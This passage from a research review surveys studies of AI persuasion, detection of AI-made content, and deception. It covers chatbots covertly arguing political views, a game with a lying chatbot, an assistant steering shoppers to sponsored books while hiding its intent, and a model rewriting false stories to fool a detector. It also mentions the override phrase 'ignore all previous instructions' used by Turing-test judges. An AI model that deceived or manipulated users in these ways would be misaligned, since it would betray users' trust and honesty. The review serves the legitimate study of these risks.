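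Fabricated or selective data moved opinion in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time when the argument opposed the reader's view, and 35 per cent of the time when it agreed. Exploiting uncertainty, which means challenging the reader to prove a claim false, did so 57 and 28 per cent of the time, respectively. Part of this difference is probably again because people who already agree have less room to move. But these two tactics also moved opponents significantly more than purely factual arguments did, even though both groups of opponents had the same room to move. Yeo and colleagues report no such advantage for the other six tactics. They picked topics on which many people had no firm opinion, so the tactics might achieve less on a subject like abortion.

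Doubting the evidence did not always stop people from being persuaded by it. Yeo and colleagues asked ten more people to think aloud as they read. One was sceptical of the invented emissions figures but thought the general point could be right, and moved from strongly opposing a ban on petrol cars to neutral.

The two studies found different results about who is most at risk. Both used the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. Yeo and colleagues found that people with high scores changed their view less when a deceptive argument opposed it, while Danry and colleagues found that high scores gave no clear protection. Danry and colleagues suggest that people defer to an AI presented as a fact-checker, which could explain the difference. The results for self-rated knowledge also conflict. People who said they knew a topic well resisted the deceptive arguments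 better in Yeo's experiment, but in Danry's they were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. These ratings partly captured how much people thought they knew.

### Hidden objectives without special tactics

A company with something to sell might not need any of these tactics. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) compared a neutral AI agent with two manipulative ones in financial and emotional decisions. Both manipulative agents had a hidden incentive to steer people towards a particular option, and one also had a set of psychological strategies.

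The strategies made almost no difference to how often people made the harmful choice. The effect size for the difference between the two manipulative agents was between 0.02 and 0.06, and statisticians consider 0.2 small. The strategies did have some effect on how people rated the options. For financial decisions, the agent with strategies shifted ratings of the best option by 0.84 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) relative to the neutral agent, while the agent with only the hidden incentive shifted them by 0.59. For emotional decisions, the shift was smaller with strategies (0.54) than without them (0.66).

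If the same result holds in shops, a retailer that wanted Ellie to sell sponsored headphones would gain little by teaching it psychological tricks. Telling it which product to favour might be enough, and researchers have since tried something similar with sponsored books.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people while they used it for their own purposes. The team built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income,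 a regular payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end 632 of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments shifted support by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question measure, and the open conversation shifted it by 0.36. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. The covert arguments moved that vote by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

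One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it connects naturally with work and money, and during the experiment they added news stories and suggested topics to create more chances to raise it. Even so, 40 per cent of people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. Other subjects would have been even harder to raise, since only 0.3 per cent of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04 per cent concerned abortion.

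The rarity of the covert arguments explained only part of their weak effect. Adjusting for the people who never received them raised the estimated effect only to 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but did not change their minds more. The covert remarks were also short, with the sentences that named basic income totaling about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the evidence that persuasion depends on how much information people receive.

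Timing made the contrast look larger. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have read their last argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among those whose chats offered an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the covert effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers caution against treating that figure as causal, because it depends on how people used the chatbot.

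The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that such reactions would deter companies from pushing harder, although use did not fall detectably during the experiment. But persuasion still worked when people recognised it. People who had the open conversation were far more likely than the covert group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they moved about ten times as far.

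### From the laboratory to lasting change

The laboratory effects are real, but they fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy contests again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Velez and colleagues cancelled their planned follow-up because the covert effect was very small, so nobody knows how long their 21-point shift lasted.

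A rough estimate of lasting change outside the laboratory has to include both fading and reach:

average lasting change = share of people reached × immediate shift × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose a campaign's chatbot could draw 5 per cent of voters into a long political conversation. If it moved them by 13 points and 14 per cent of that effect lasted until the election, the average change across all voters would be 0.05 × 13 × 0.14, or about 0.09 points on the agreement scale. A change that small could still matter in a very close election. Repeated conversations might add up, but these experiments did not test that.

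This calculation is less reassuring when the user brings up the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to be balanced or to present social media more favourably. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot did not have to wait for the subject to come up, because it was already the topic of the conversation. Ellie's case is similar, because a shopper who asks which headphones to buy has already chosen the topic, and the effect has to last only until she pays.

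## Can people tell that something was made by a machine?

People usually do little better than guessing when asked whether a picture, a video or a piece of writing is artificial. In short text chats, they have mistaken a chatbot for the human more often than they correctly identified the human. Some people who regularly write with chatbots recognise AI articles very reliably. But knowing the origin may not help much, because telling people that an AI had written a political message made it no less persuasive in a large American experiment.

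In most of these experiments people choose between two answers, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. Participants are also warned that some of the material may be artificial. Nobody has to give that warning outside the laboratory, so people are probably worse at detecting artificial material in everyday life.

### Pictures, video and voices

A deepfake is AI-generated content that passes for the real thing, usually in order to deceive. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

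| Medium | Average accuracy | Range of uncertainty | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% | 8 |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% | 15 |
| All media | 56% | 49–62% | 67 |

Every range includes 50 per cent, so Diel and colleagues describe people as performing at chance. But the ranges are wide, and the one for audio is also consistent with people being quite good at recognising artificial voices. The team last searched for papers in October 2024, so these figures don't cover image and video generators released since then.

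Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still pictures with 13,197 participants and found an accuracy of 56.1 per cent. That is reliably above chance but too low to be much use, even though the brain handles faces in a specialised way. Participants did better on real faces than on fake ones. Diel and colleagues' analysis fits this pattern, with only a 39 per cent chance of catching a deepfake on one measure. A habit of answering "real" when unsure would explain both results.

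Spoken conversation seems easier to judge. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues with 72.8 per cent accuracy, rising to 83.6 per cent for dialogues between a person and a machine. Nine AI models averaged 45 per cent on the same task, and the best reached 63 per cent.

### Writing

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 covering text, images and voices. People's accuracy varied widely but clustered around chance. People did slightly better in one of the larger recent experiments on text. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) asked 214 people to judge 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by language models. They were right about 59 per cent of the time, while two automated detectors reached 88 per cent.

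Some people do far better than this. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for the upper limit of human accuracy in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, and their 19 annotators averaged 87.6 per cent across nine languages. This is consistent with the poor averages if a few people have a skill that most lack.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, give the best evidence of what that skill might be. They paid nine people to read English non-fiction articles, half by journalists and half by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing labelled 57 per cent of the AI articles as AI, but also 52 per cent of the human ones. The five who often wrote or edited with chatbots labelled 93 per cent of the AI articles as AI, and only about 4 per cent of the human ones.

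An inexperienced reader's verdict of "AI" has a likelihood ratio of 57/52, or about 1.1, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The same verdict from an experienced reader has a ratio of about 23. If half the articles in a pile are AI-generated, the experienced reader's verdict raises the probability that a given article is one of them from 50 per cent to about 96. Yet the inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, almost as high as the experienced readers' 4.4.

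The five experienced readers then judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, including some written with prompts to avoid detection. The group's majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. Individually, they were less reliable. One reader caught only 17 per cent of the o1-pro articles, and none of those that the model had tried to make more human. Nine people is also a very small sample, and all three models date from 2024.

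### Conversation

A machine should be easier to identify in conversation, because people can ask it questions. Alan Turing proposed a conversational test in 1950. In the standard version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on five-minute games played by 284 students and paid online participants. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time when the models were instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With only a basic instruction to seem human, the rates fell to 36 and 38 per cent. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

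Jones and Bergen first posted these results in March 2025, as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They later tripled the conversation time to 15 minutes and recruited 205 new participants. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Judges took it for the human 59 per cent of the time.

The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games, so they were right in only 27 per cent. If they couldn't see any difference, they would have been right in half. They must have been responding to a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4.5, unlike the human participants, had been told to act like a teenager who uses slang.

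The result also holds in a language with less training data. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from formal written Finnish. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The experiment was small, but it showed no sign of the advantage the researchers expected Finns to have.

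Chatbots used to be easier to spot. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a large public game in which people chatted with one unknown partner and guessed whether it was a person or a chatbot. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a chatbot.

### Why the usual cues mislead

People could fail to recognise AI writing because it no longer differs from human writing, or because they miss the differences that remain. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these explanations. The researchers collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. Each of 3,824 participants then saw one human answer and one AI answer and had to say which was which. The AI answer came from GPT-4 for about half the participants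 and from GPT-5, released in 2025, for the rest.

People were worse at telling the newer model's answers from human ones. Their sensitivity score, on which 0 means guessing, fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when the task was to find the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when it was to find the human's. Someone with a score of 0.27 and no preference for either answer would be right about 55 per cent of the time.

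A simple statistical model using 12 features, such as length, typos and punctuation, could still separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. But the features that mattered had changed. GPT-4 wrote noticeably longer answers than people did. GPT-5 didn't, but it used denser punctuation and made fewer typos. Many participants still treated length as a sign of AI and made little use of the features that now worked.

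Current AI models can detect AI-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one document at a time with no tools or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Readers who want to know whether AI wrote an article may therefore do better to ask a chatbot than to guess.

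Human judges tend to rely on style. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges most often cited language, such as a typo or a casual phrase, as the reason for their verdict. The Finnish judges were wrong more often than right when they relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish. They did somewhat better when they considered whether a respondent seemed to have memories, tastes and feelings of their own, but judges who used this approach were less confident in their final verdicts.

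Inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experienced readers knew which words chatbots overused. The inexperienced readers also thought correct grammar pointed to a human author, although people make more grammatical errors than chatbots do. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people wrongly took personal pronouns as a sign of a human writer.

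These cues are easy to fake, since anyone can tell a chatbot to write casually, leave out a comma or say "I" more often. In an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Jeffrey Hancock warned that developers could exploit people's assumptions about such cues to make a machine seem "more human than human". His team found that people could identify AI-written profiles on sites such as OkCupid and Airbnb only 50 to 52 per cent of the time.

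Asking about human experiences, such as falling in love, doesn't help much either. Such questions were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, perhaps because models have read many descriptions of these experiences. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. But few judges tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

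### What practice and training add

The evidence that using chatbots teaches people to recognise them is mixed. Russell and colleagues' experiment suggests that it does, but Jones and Bergen found no such benefit in any of their three experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, but not at picking out the human's, and had no advantage with GPT-4.

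The kind of use probably matters. Russell's experienced readers wrote or edited text with chatbots for a living or as a regular habit, which is closer to studying the style than asking for a recipe. They also had whole articles to examine, rather than a few short messages from a model playing a character. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use chatbots, so people with a good ear for prose may also be drawn to this sort of work.

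Practice without instruction helps little. Kalashnikova and colleagues' participants improved by only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent as they went along. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants improved over the first 15 to 20 news items, but after about 30 they got worse and increasingly answered "fake". That could be a problem for anyone hoping to stay alert through a whole day online.

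Deliberate help improves accuracy more. In the experiments that Diel and colleagues pooled, measures such as training with feedback, AI assistance and exaggerating a deepfake's flaws brought accuracy to about 65 per cent. For faces, Stockner and colleagues found 62.2 per cent accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) describes the results of such efforts as mixed. Even at 65 per cent, people get about one in three wrong, and the Zhao experiment suggests that they would need retraining whenever the models change.

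### Does it help to know?

People would not need skill to spot AI-generated content if it were labelled. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some of it, partly in the hope that people will read labelled material more critically.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

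The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 2 points. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

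The label's wording may have weakened the test. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* that the label described an expert model trained in US policy, which sounds like a recommendation. Few people had firm views on the topics, and the messages relied on evidence, which may persuade people no matter who supplies it. A plain "AI-generated" label on an emotional appeal might have more effect.

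Some earlier studies did find that AI labels had a negative effect. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in one experiment judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. But that experiment asked people how persuasive the arguments were, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether arguments changed people's minds. Their result fits with Velez and colleagues' experiment, in which the open conversation changed people's views even though they knew they were talking to a chatbot.

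Labels can even mislead. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated eight science posts that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. An AI label made the true posts seem less credible and the false ones seem more credible. The researchers suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, though that doesn't explain why the true posts lost credibility. The experiment used only eight posts, so the result may not generalise.

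### Origin and truth

A person can know that a machine wrote something without knowing whether it is true. Loth and colleagues therefore asked 1,054 people to rate news items on two scales, one for human or machine and one for legitimate or fake. About 98 per cent of the items came from AI models, the newest of them GPT-4o, so the study is a poor test of whether people can tell human and machine writing apart. But using separate scales is the right approach, because an AI's accurate summary of a true story is machine-made but not misinformation.

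How much a text's origin reveals about its truth depends on who uses AI. Suppose AI writes 40 per cent of false health posts and 20 per cent of true ones. Learning that an AI wrote a post then doubles the odds that it is false. If nearly everyone starts writing with AI and the shares rise to 90 and 80 per cent, the same discovery multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, so even a perfect detector's finding that an AI wrote a post would reveal almost nothing about whether it is true. Origin also becomes harder to detect as people mix their own writing with a machine's. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the origin of the prose 96.5 per cent of the time when a text was fully AI-written, but only 81 per cent of the time when an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas.

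Knowing that a machine wrote something sometimes exposes a lie. Anyone who recognised the AI accounts in the Reddit experiment as machines would have known that their life stories were false. But Ellie tells no such story, and although the shopper knows from the start that she is talking to a chatbot, she can't learn about the commission on the headphones from that.

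## Can people tell when a chatbot is misleading them?

People usually can't tell. In a game where players knew that one of two chatbots was allowed to lie, they picked the right one 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a shopping experiment, fewer than one in four people who hadn't been warned noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored books. Warnings and labels helped more people notice, but over half of those who got them still chose a sponsored book.

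### Lies between people

People are not much better at catching each other. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. Their judgments were right 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies, so they mistook 39 per cent of truths for lies. A verdict of "lie" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 47/39, or 1.2, the same as Ellie's praise for the sponsored headphones.

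People may miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs away, and there is some support for both explanations. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, though this is among the least reliable signs of lying. But *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work concluded that people rely largely on valid signs and fail mainly because those signs are weak. That work includes *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Chatbots have no gaze to avert and seldom seem incompetent.

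### Truth bias and the truth default

Bond and DePaulo's figures also show truth bias, the tendency to assume that what one is told is true. If half the statements are lies, judges with those rates call 57 per cent of all statements true. The communication researcher Timothy Levine built truth-default theory around this tendency. It holds that people normally believe what they are told without weighing up whether it is honest, and start to consider deception only when something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a clash with facts they already know.

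The habit makes sense if most of what people hear is honest. Experiments usually make half the statements lies, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines using Bond and DePaulo's data. Accuracy depends on that mix:

accuracy = share of truths × 61% + share of lies × 47%

Accuracy is 54 per cent when truths and lies are equally common, and 60 per cent when only 5 per cent of statements are lies. In the second case, someone who believed everything would be right 95 per cent of the time but would fall for every lie.

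According to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), evidence and confessions are the best ways to expose a lie in everyday life. Judges in most experiments have neither, and language models do no better than those judges under the same restriction. In the paper's test, four models judged 700 statements and were right 54.6 per cent of the time unaided and 54.5 per cent when they could consult the research literature on deception.

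According to a rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, people don't believe others by default. When they have only weak clues about whether someone is lying, they rely on what they know about the situation, so they lean towards disbelief where they expect lies. Some users may approach chatbots this way. When *The Decision to Verify* (2026) asked people about their experience with a chatbot, 31 volunteered that they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 that they trusted them, while 149 didn't mention trust. But people who say they distrust chatbots may still follow their advice.

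### A game with one deceptive chatbot

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) turned lie detection into a detective game and ran it for three days at an Italian science festival. A player read about an invented crime, such as a theft of bank passwords, then asked two chatbots up to four questions each. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Hidden instructions told one to answer truthfully and allowed the other to deceive when it chose, so players couldn't use the old riddle's trick for catching a guard who always lies. The instructions also told both chatbots that the player would permanently shut off whichever one seemed guilty, so the honest one had to be persuasive too.

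Visitors completed 415 games and picked the deceptive chatbot in 235 of them, or 56.6 per cent, which is slightly better than guessing. Asking more questions didn't help, since players who used all eight questions were right 56.4 per cent of the time. Players did worst (46.7 per cent) when the deceptive chatbot was a villain impersonating a superhero, although the differences between the three cases could be due to chance.

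In 65 per cent of games, players tested the chatbots' stories by asking both much the same questions, but this made no clear difference to their accuracy. Players who asked about specific facts, such as timestamps, were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who didn't. Both chatbots knew the shared facts of the case, so these questions may not have helped players tell them apart. Players who directly accused a chatbot were right 51 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for those who didn't. They may have already made up their minds by then, and an accusation also gives a chatbot the chance to write a convincing denial.

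The more useful signs were in how the deceptive chatbot wrote. It asked the player questions about three times as often as the honest one (0.36 per answer, against 0.12). It used a hedge, such as "perhaps" or "probably", in 30 per cent of its answers, compared with 17 per cent for the honest one. Its answers were a little shorter, averaging 71 words instead of 75.

Candussio and colleagues fitted a statistical formula to the differences between the two chatbots on these features and on their use of trailing dots. The formula identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6 per cent of games they had left out of the fitting. Questions to the player were the most useful predictor, followed by hedges. Accusing whichever chatbot used fewer words would have been right 60.8 per cent of the time, which is also more often than the players were right.

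The comparison is a little unfair to the players. The formula was trained on hundreds of games labelled with the answers, whereas a visitor might play only once and wasn't told to watch for style. The formula's accuracy is typical of such methods. Pfründer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 3,653 trained models whose accuracy averaged 74.4 per cent.

These cues might not last, either. Pfründer and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.3 rewrite false personal stories to get a trained detector to classify them as true. The model had up to ten attempts at each story, with feedback after each attempt, and succeeded 91 per cent of the time.

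The game was a public pilot, so it can't give a precise figure for people in general. The researchers didn't know how much experience the visitors had with chatbots, and some may have played more than once, so there may have been fewer than 415 players. All the results come from one model, in Italian, with three invented cases. Players also had an advantage over ordinary users because they knew that exactly one of the two chatbots was allowed to deceive them. The shopper has no second, honest Ellie to compare with the first, and nobody has told her to look for a lie.

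### Advice that is always wrong

People who use the same chatbot repeatedly might still learn from its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this in four experiments. In the first two, students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the researchers had it argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, a question the student was unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer. The researchers told students that the chatbot might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

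Some students were told the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the chatbot persuaded 95 per cent of them if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80 per cent if it had been right on half and 61 per cent if it had been wrong on all four. Among students who were not told the answers, the figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent, so they relied on the chatbot about as much after it had defended four wrong answers as after it had defended four right ones.

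The third experiment gave the chatbot a harder task, because the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, the chatbot talked 48 per cent of students out of the right answer if it had always been wrong before, and 38 per cent if it had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 21 and 67 per cent. Feedback protected students from a chatbot that was always wrong, but it made them more vulnerable to one that told the truth four times and then argued for a falsehood. A manipulator could therefore give honest advice on small matters so that people would be more likely to believe a later lie about something important.

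Students who recognised bad advice still didn't know the reason for it. The always-wrong chatbot had been instructed to mislead them, but after feedback they rated it about equally likely to have made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and to have followed such instructions (5.9).

People's prior knowledge gave them some protection. Across the experiments, when people were 90 per cent sure of their own answer, chatbots were about 17 percentage points less likely to persuade them of a false answer than a true one. When people were 50 per cent sure, the difference was only about 1 point.

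### The sponsored books

The students could at least have checked each answer against a fact, but slanted shopping advice seldom contains one decisive error. A 2024 experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, found that a GPT-4 shopping assistant could influence what people chose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and the readers expected to receive the book they picked. A computer randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored.

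The first group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The second group's chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The third group's chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. People in the fourth group used the same persuasive chatbot, but they were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. The fifth group's chatbot was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

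| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
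| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Replacing search with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose sponsored books, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly.

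After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were really sponsored. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50 per cent. Anyone who said no scored zero. The table gives the average score across everyone in the group, so it reflects both how many people noticed the promotion and how accurately they identified the sponsored books.

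With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3 per cent of people noticed something, and on average 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9 per cent. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, only 14.6 per cent noticed something, and 68 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. So most people who scored badly had not suspected anything, while those who became suspicious could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

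The labels and warning roughly doubled the detection score, but 35 per cent is surprisingly low for people who had the answer on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly labelled advertising didn't count as bias, in which case the score understates how much they noticed.

More surprisingly, the labels made no significant difference to what people chose. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a reduction of about ten points from none. Even a ten-point reduction would have left about half of people choosing sponsored books. Similarly, the reader in Yeo and colleagues' study who doubted some invented figures still changed position.

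The chatbots rarely lied to promote sponsored books. They made demonstrably false claims in favour of about 3 per cent more sponsored books than other books. Far more often, they praised sponsored books warmly and linked them to the reader's tastes, while attaching warnings to the alternatives or describing them in a flat line or two. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives in these ways. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal. But it suggests why people noticed so little, since someone looking for exaggerated praise could easily miss a dull description of a book she might have preferred.

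After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. The share fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that they learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

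Most people who wanted their book before the explanation still wanted it afterwards, and Salvi and colleagues conclude from this that the chatbots had created real conviction. They may be right, but the steering also did these people little harm. The computer chose sponsored books at random from those that matched each request, so they were probably about as suitable as the others. A retailer might instead promote whatever earned the most commission, and buyers might react more strongly if the product was worse. People also expected to get the book free, had one short session and agreed not to look up the books elsewhere, which would have been one of the easiest ways to catch biased advice.

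### Does fluency make people less watchful?

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) proposes a reason why chatbots arouse so little suspicion. The argument starts from epistemic vigilance, a term that Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced in 2010 for the checks people run on what others tell them. As people listen, they consider whether the speaker knows the subject, means well and has been right before, and whether the message makes sense. In this account, as in truth-default theory, people look for reasons to doubt a message and provisionally accept it if they find none.

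Some of these checks may not work on chatbots. A person who explains a difficult subject fluently has usually thought about it, and one who helps patiently has given up time. A chatbot can be fluent and patient with almost no effort, whether its answer is right or wrong. Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals". The chatbot really has them, but they don't indicate knowledge or good will as they would in a person.

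The likelihood ratio measures how strongly fluency indicates knowledge. Suppose a human adviser speaks fluently 80 per cent of the time when she knows the answer and 40 per cent of the time when she doesn't. The ratio is 2, so her fluency should move a listener from even odds to 67 per cent confidence that she knows. If a chatbot writes fluently 99 per cent of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and its fluency should not change the listener's confidence. A listener who applies the human ratio to the chatbot will be too confident, even though the chatbot has not faked anything.

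Advertising slogans also take little effort to produce, but people have learned to discount them because they know this and can see that the advertiser wants a sale. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort, responds to the person's own question and comes with no obvious motive. Maynard's hypothesis is about systems designed to be helpful, not ones deliberately set up to manipulate. But the same impressions would help Ellie, since the shopper can't see the retailer's motive. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) describes a similar "halo effect", in which people infer from a chatbot's fluency or politeness that it is also accurate.

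Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and the existing experiments fit it only in part. Maynard expects feedback about errors to restore vigilance, and feedback did help the students. Without it, they relied on the always-wrong chatbot as much as the always-right one. Its manner may have reassured them, or they may just have found its arguments convincing. Maynard also expects warnings to help, but the festival players had a clear warning and still did little better than chance. The deceptive chatbot's hedging was a familiar reason for doubt, but the players missed it, which is a different problem from the one Maynard describes.

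One test would be to compare how well people tell good advice from bad when it comes from a person and when it comes from a chatbot. The fourth experiment in the student series, which used paid online participants instead of students, comes close to this. Human advisers persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33 per cent when arguing for the wrong one, a gap of 32 percentage points. GPT-5 persuaded them 78 and 63 per cent of the time, a gap of 15. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, so the two differed in more than fluency.

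A better experiment would present the same right and wrong advice in polished and hesitant versions, and randomly tell readers that it came from a person or a chatbot. The hypothesis predicts that polish will make wrong advice more convincing, and that the effect will be as large for a chatbot as for a person. If readers discount polish when they think the advice came from a chatbot, the hypothesis is wrong. Maynard suggests testing whether adding hesitation to AI answers reduces undue trust. The hesitation would need to appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones, because otherwise readers would become more doubtful of all answers.

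### How often would a suspicion be right?

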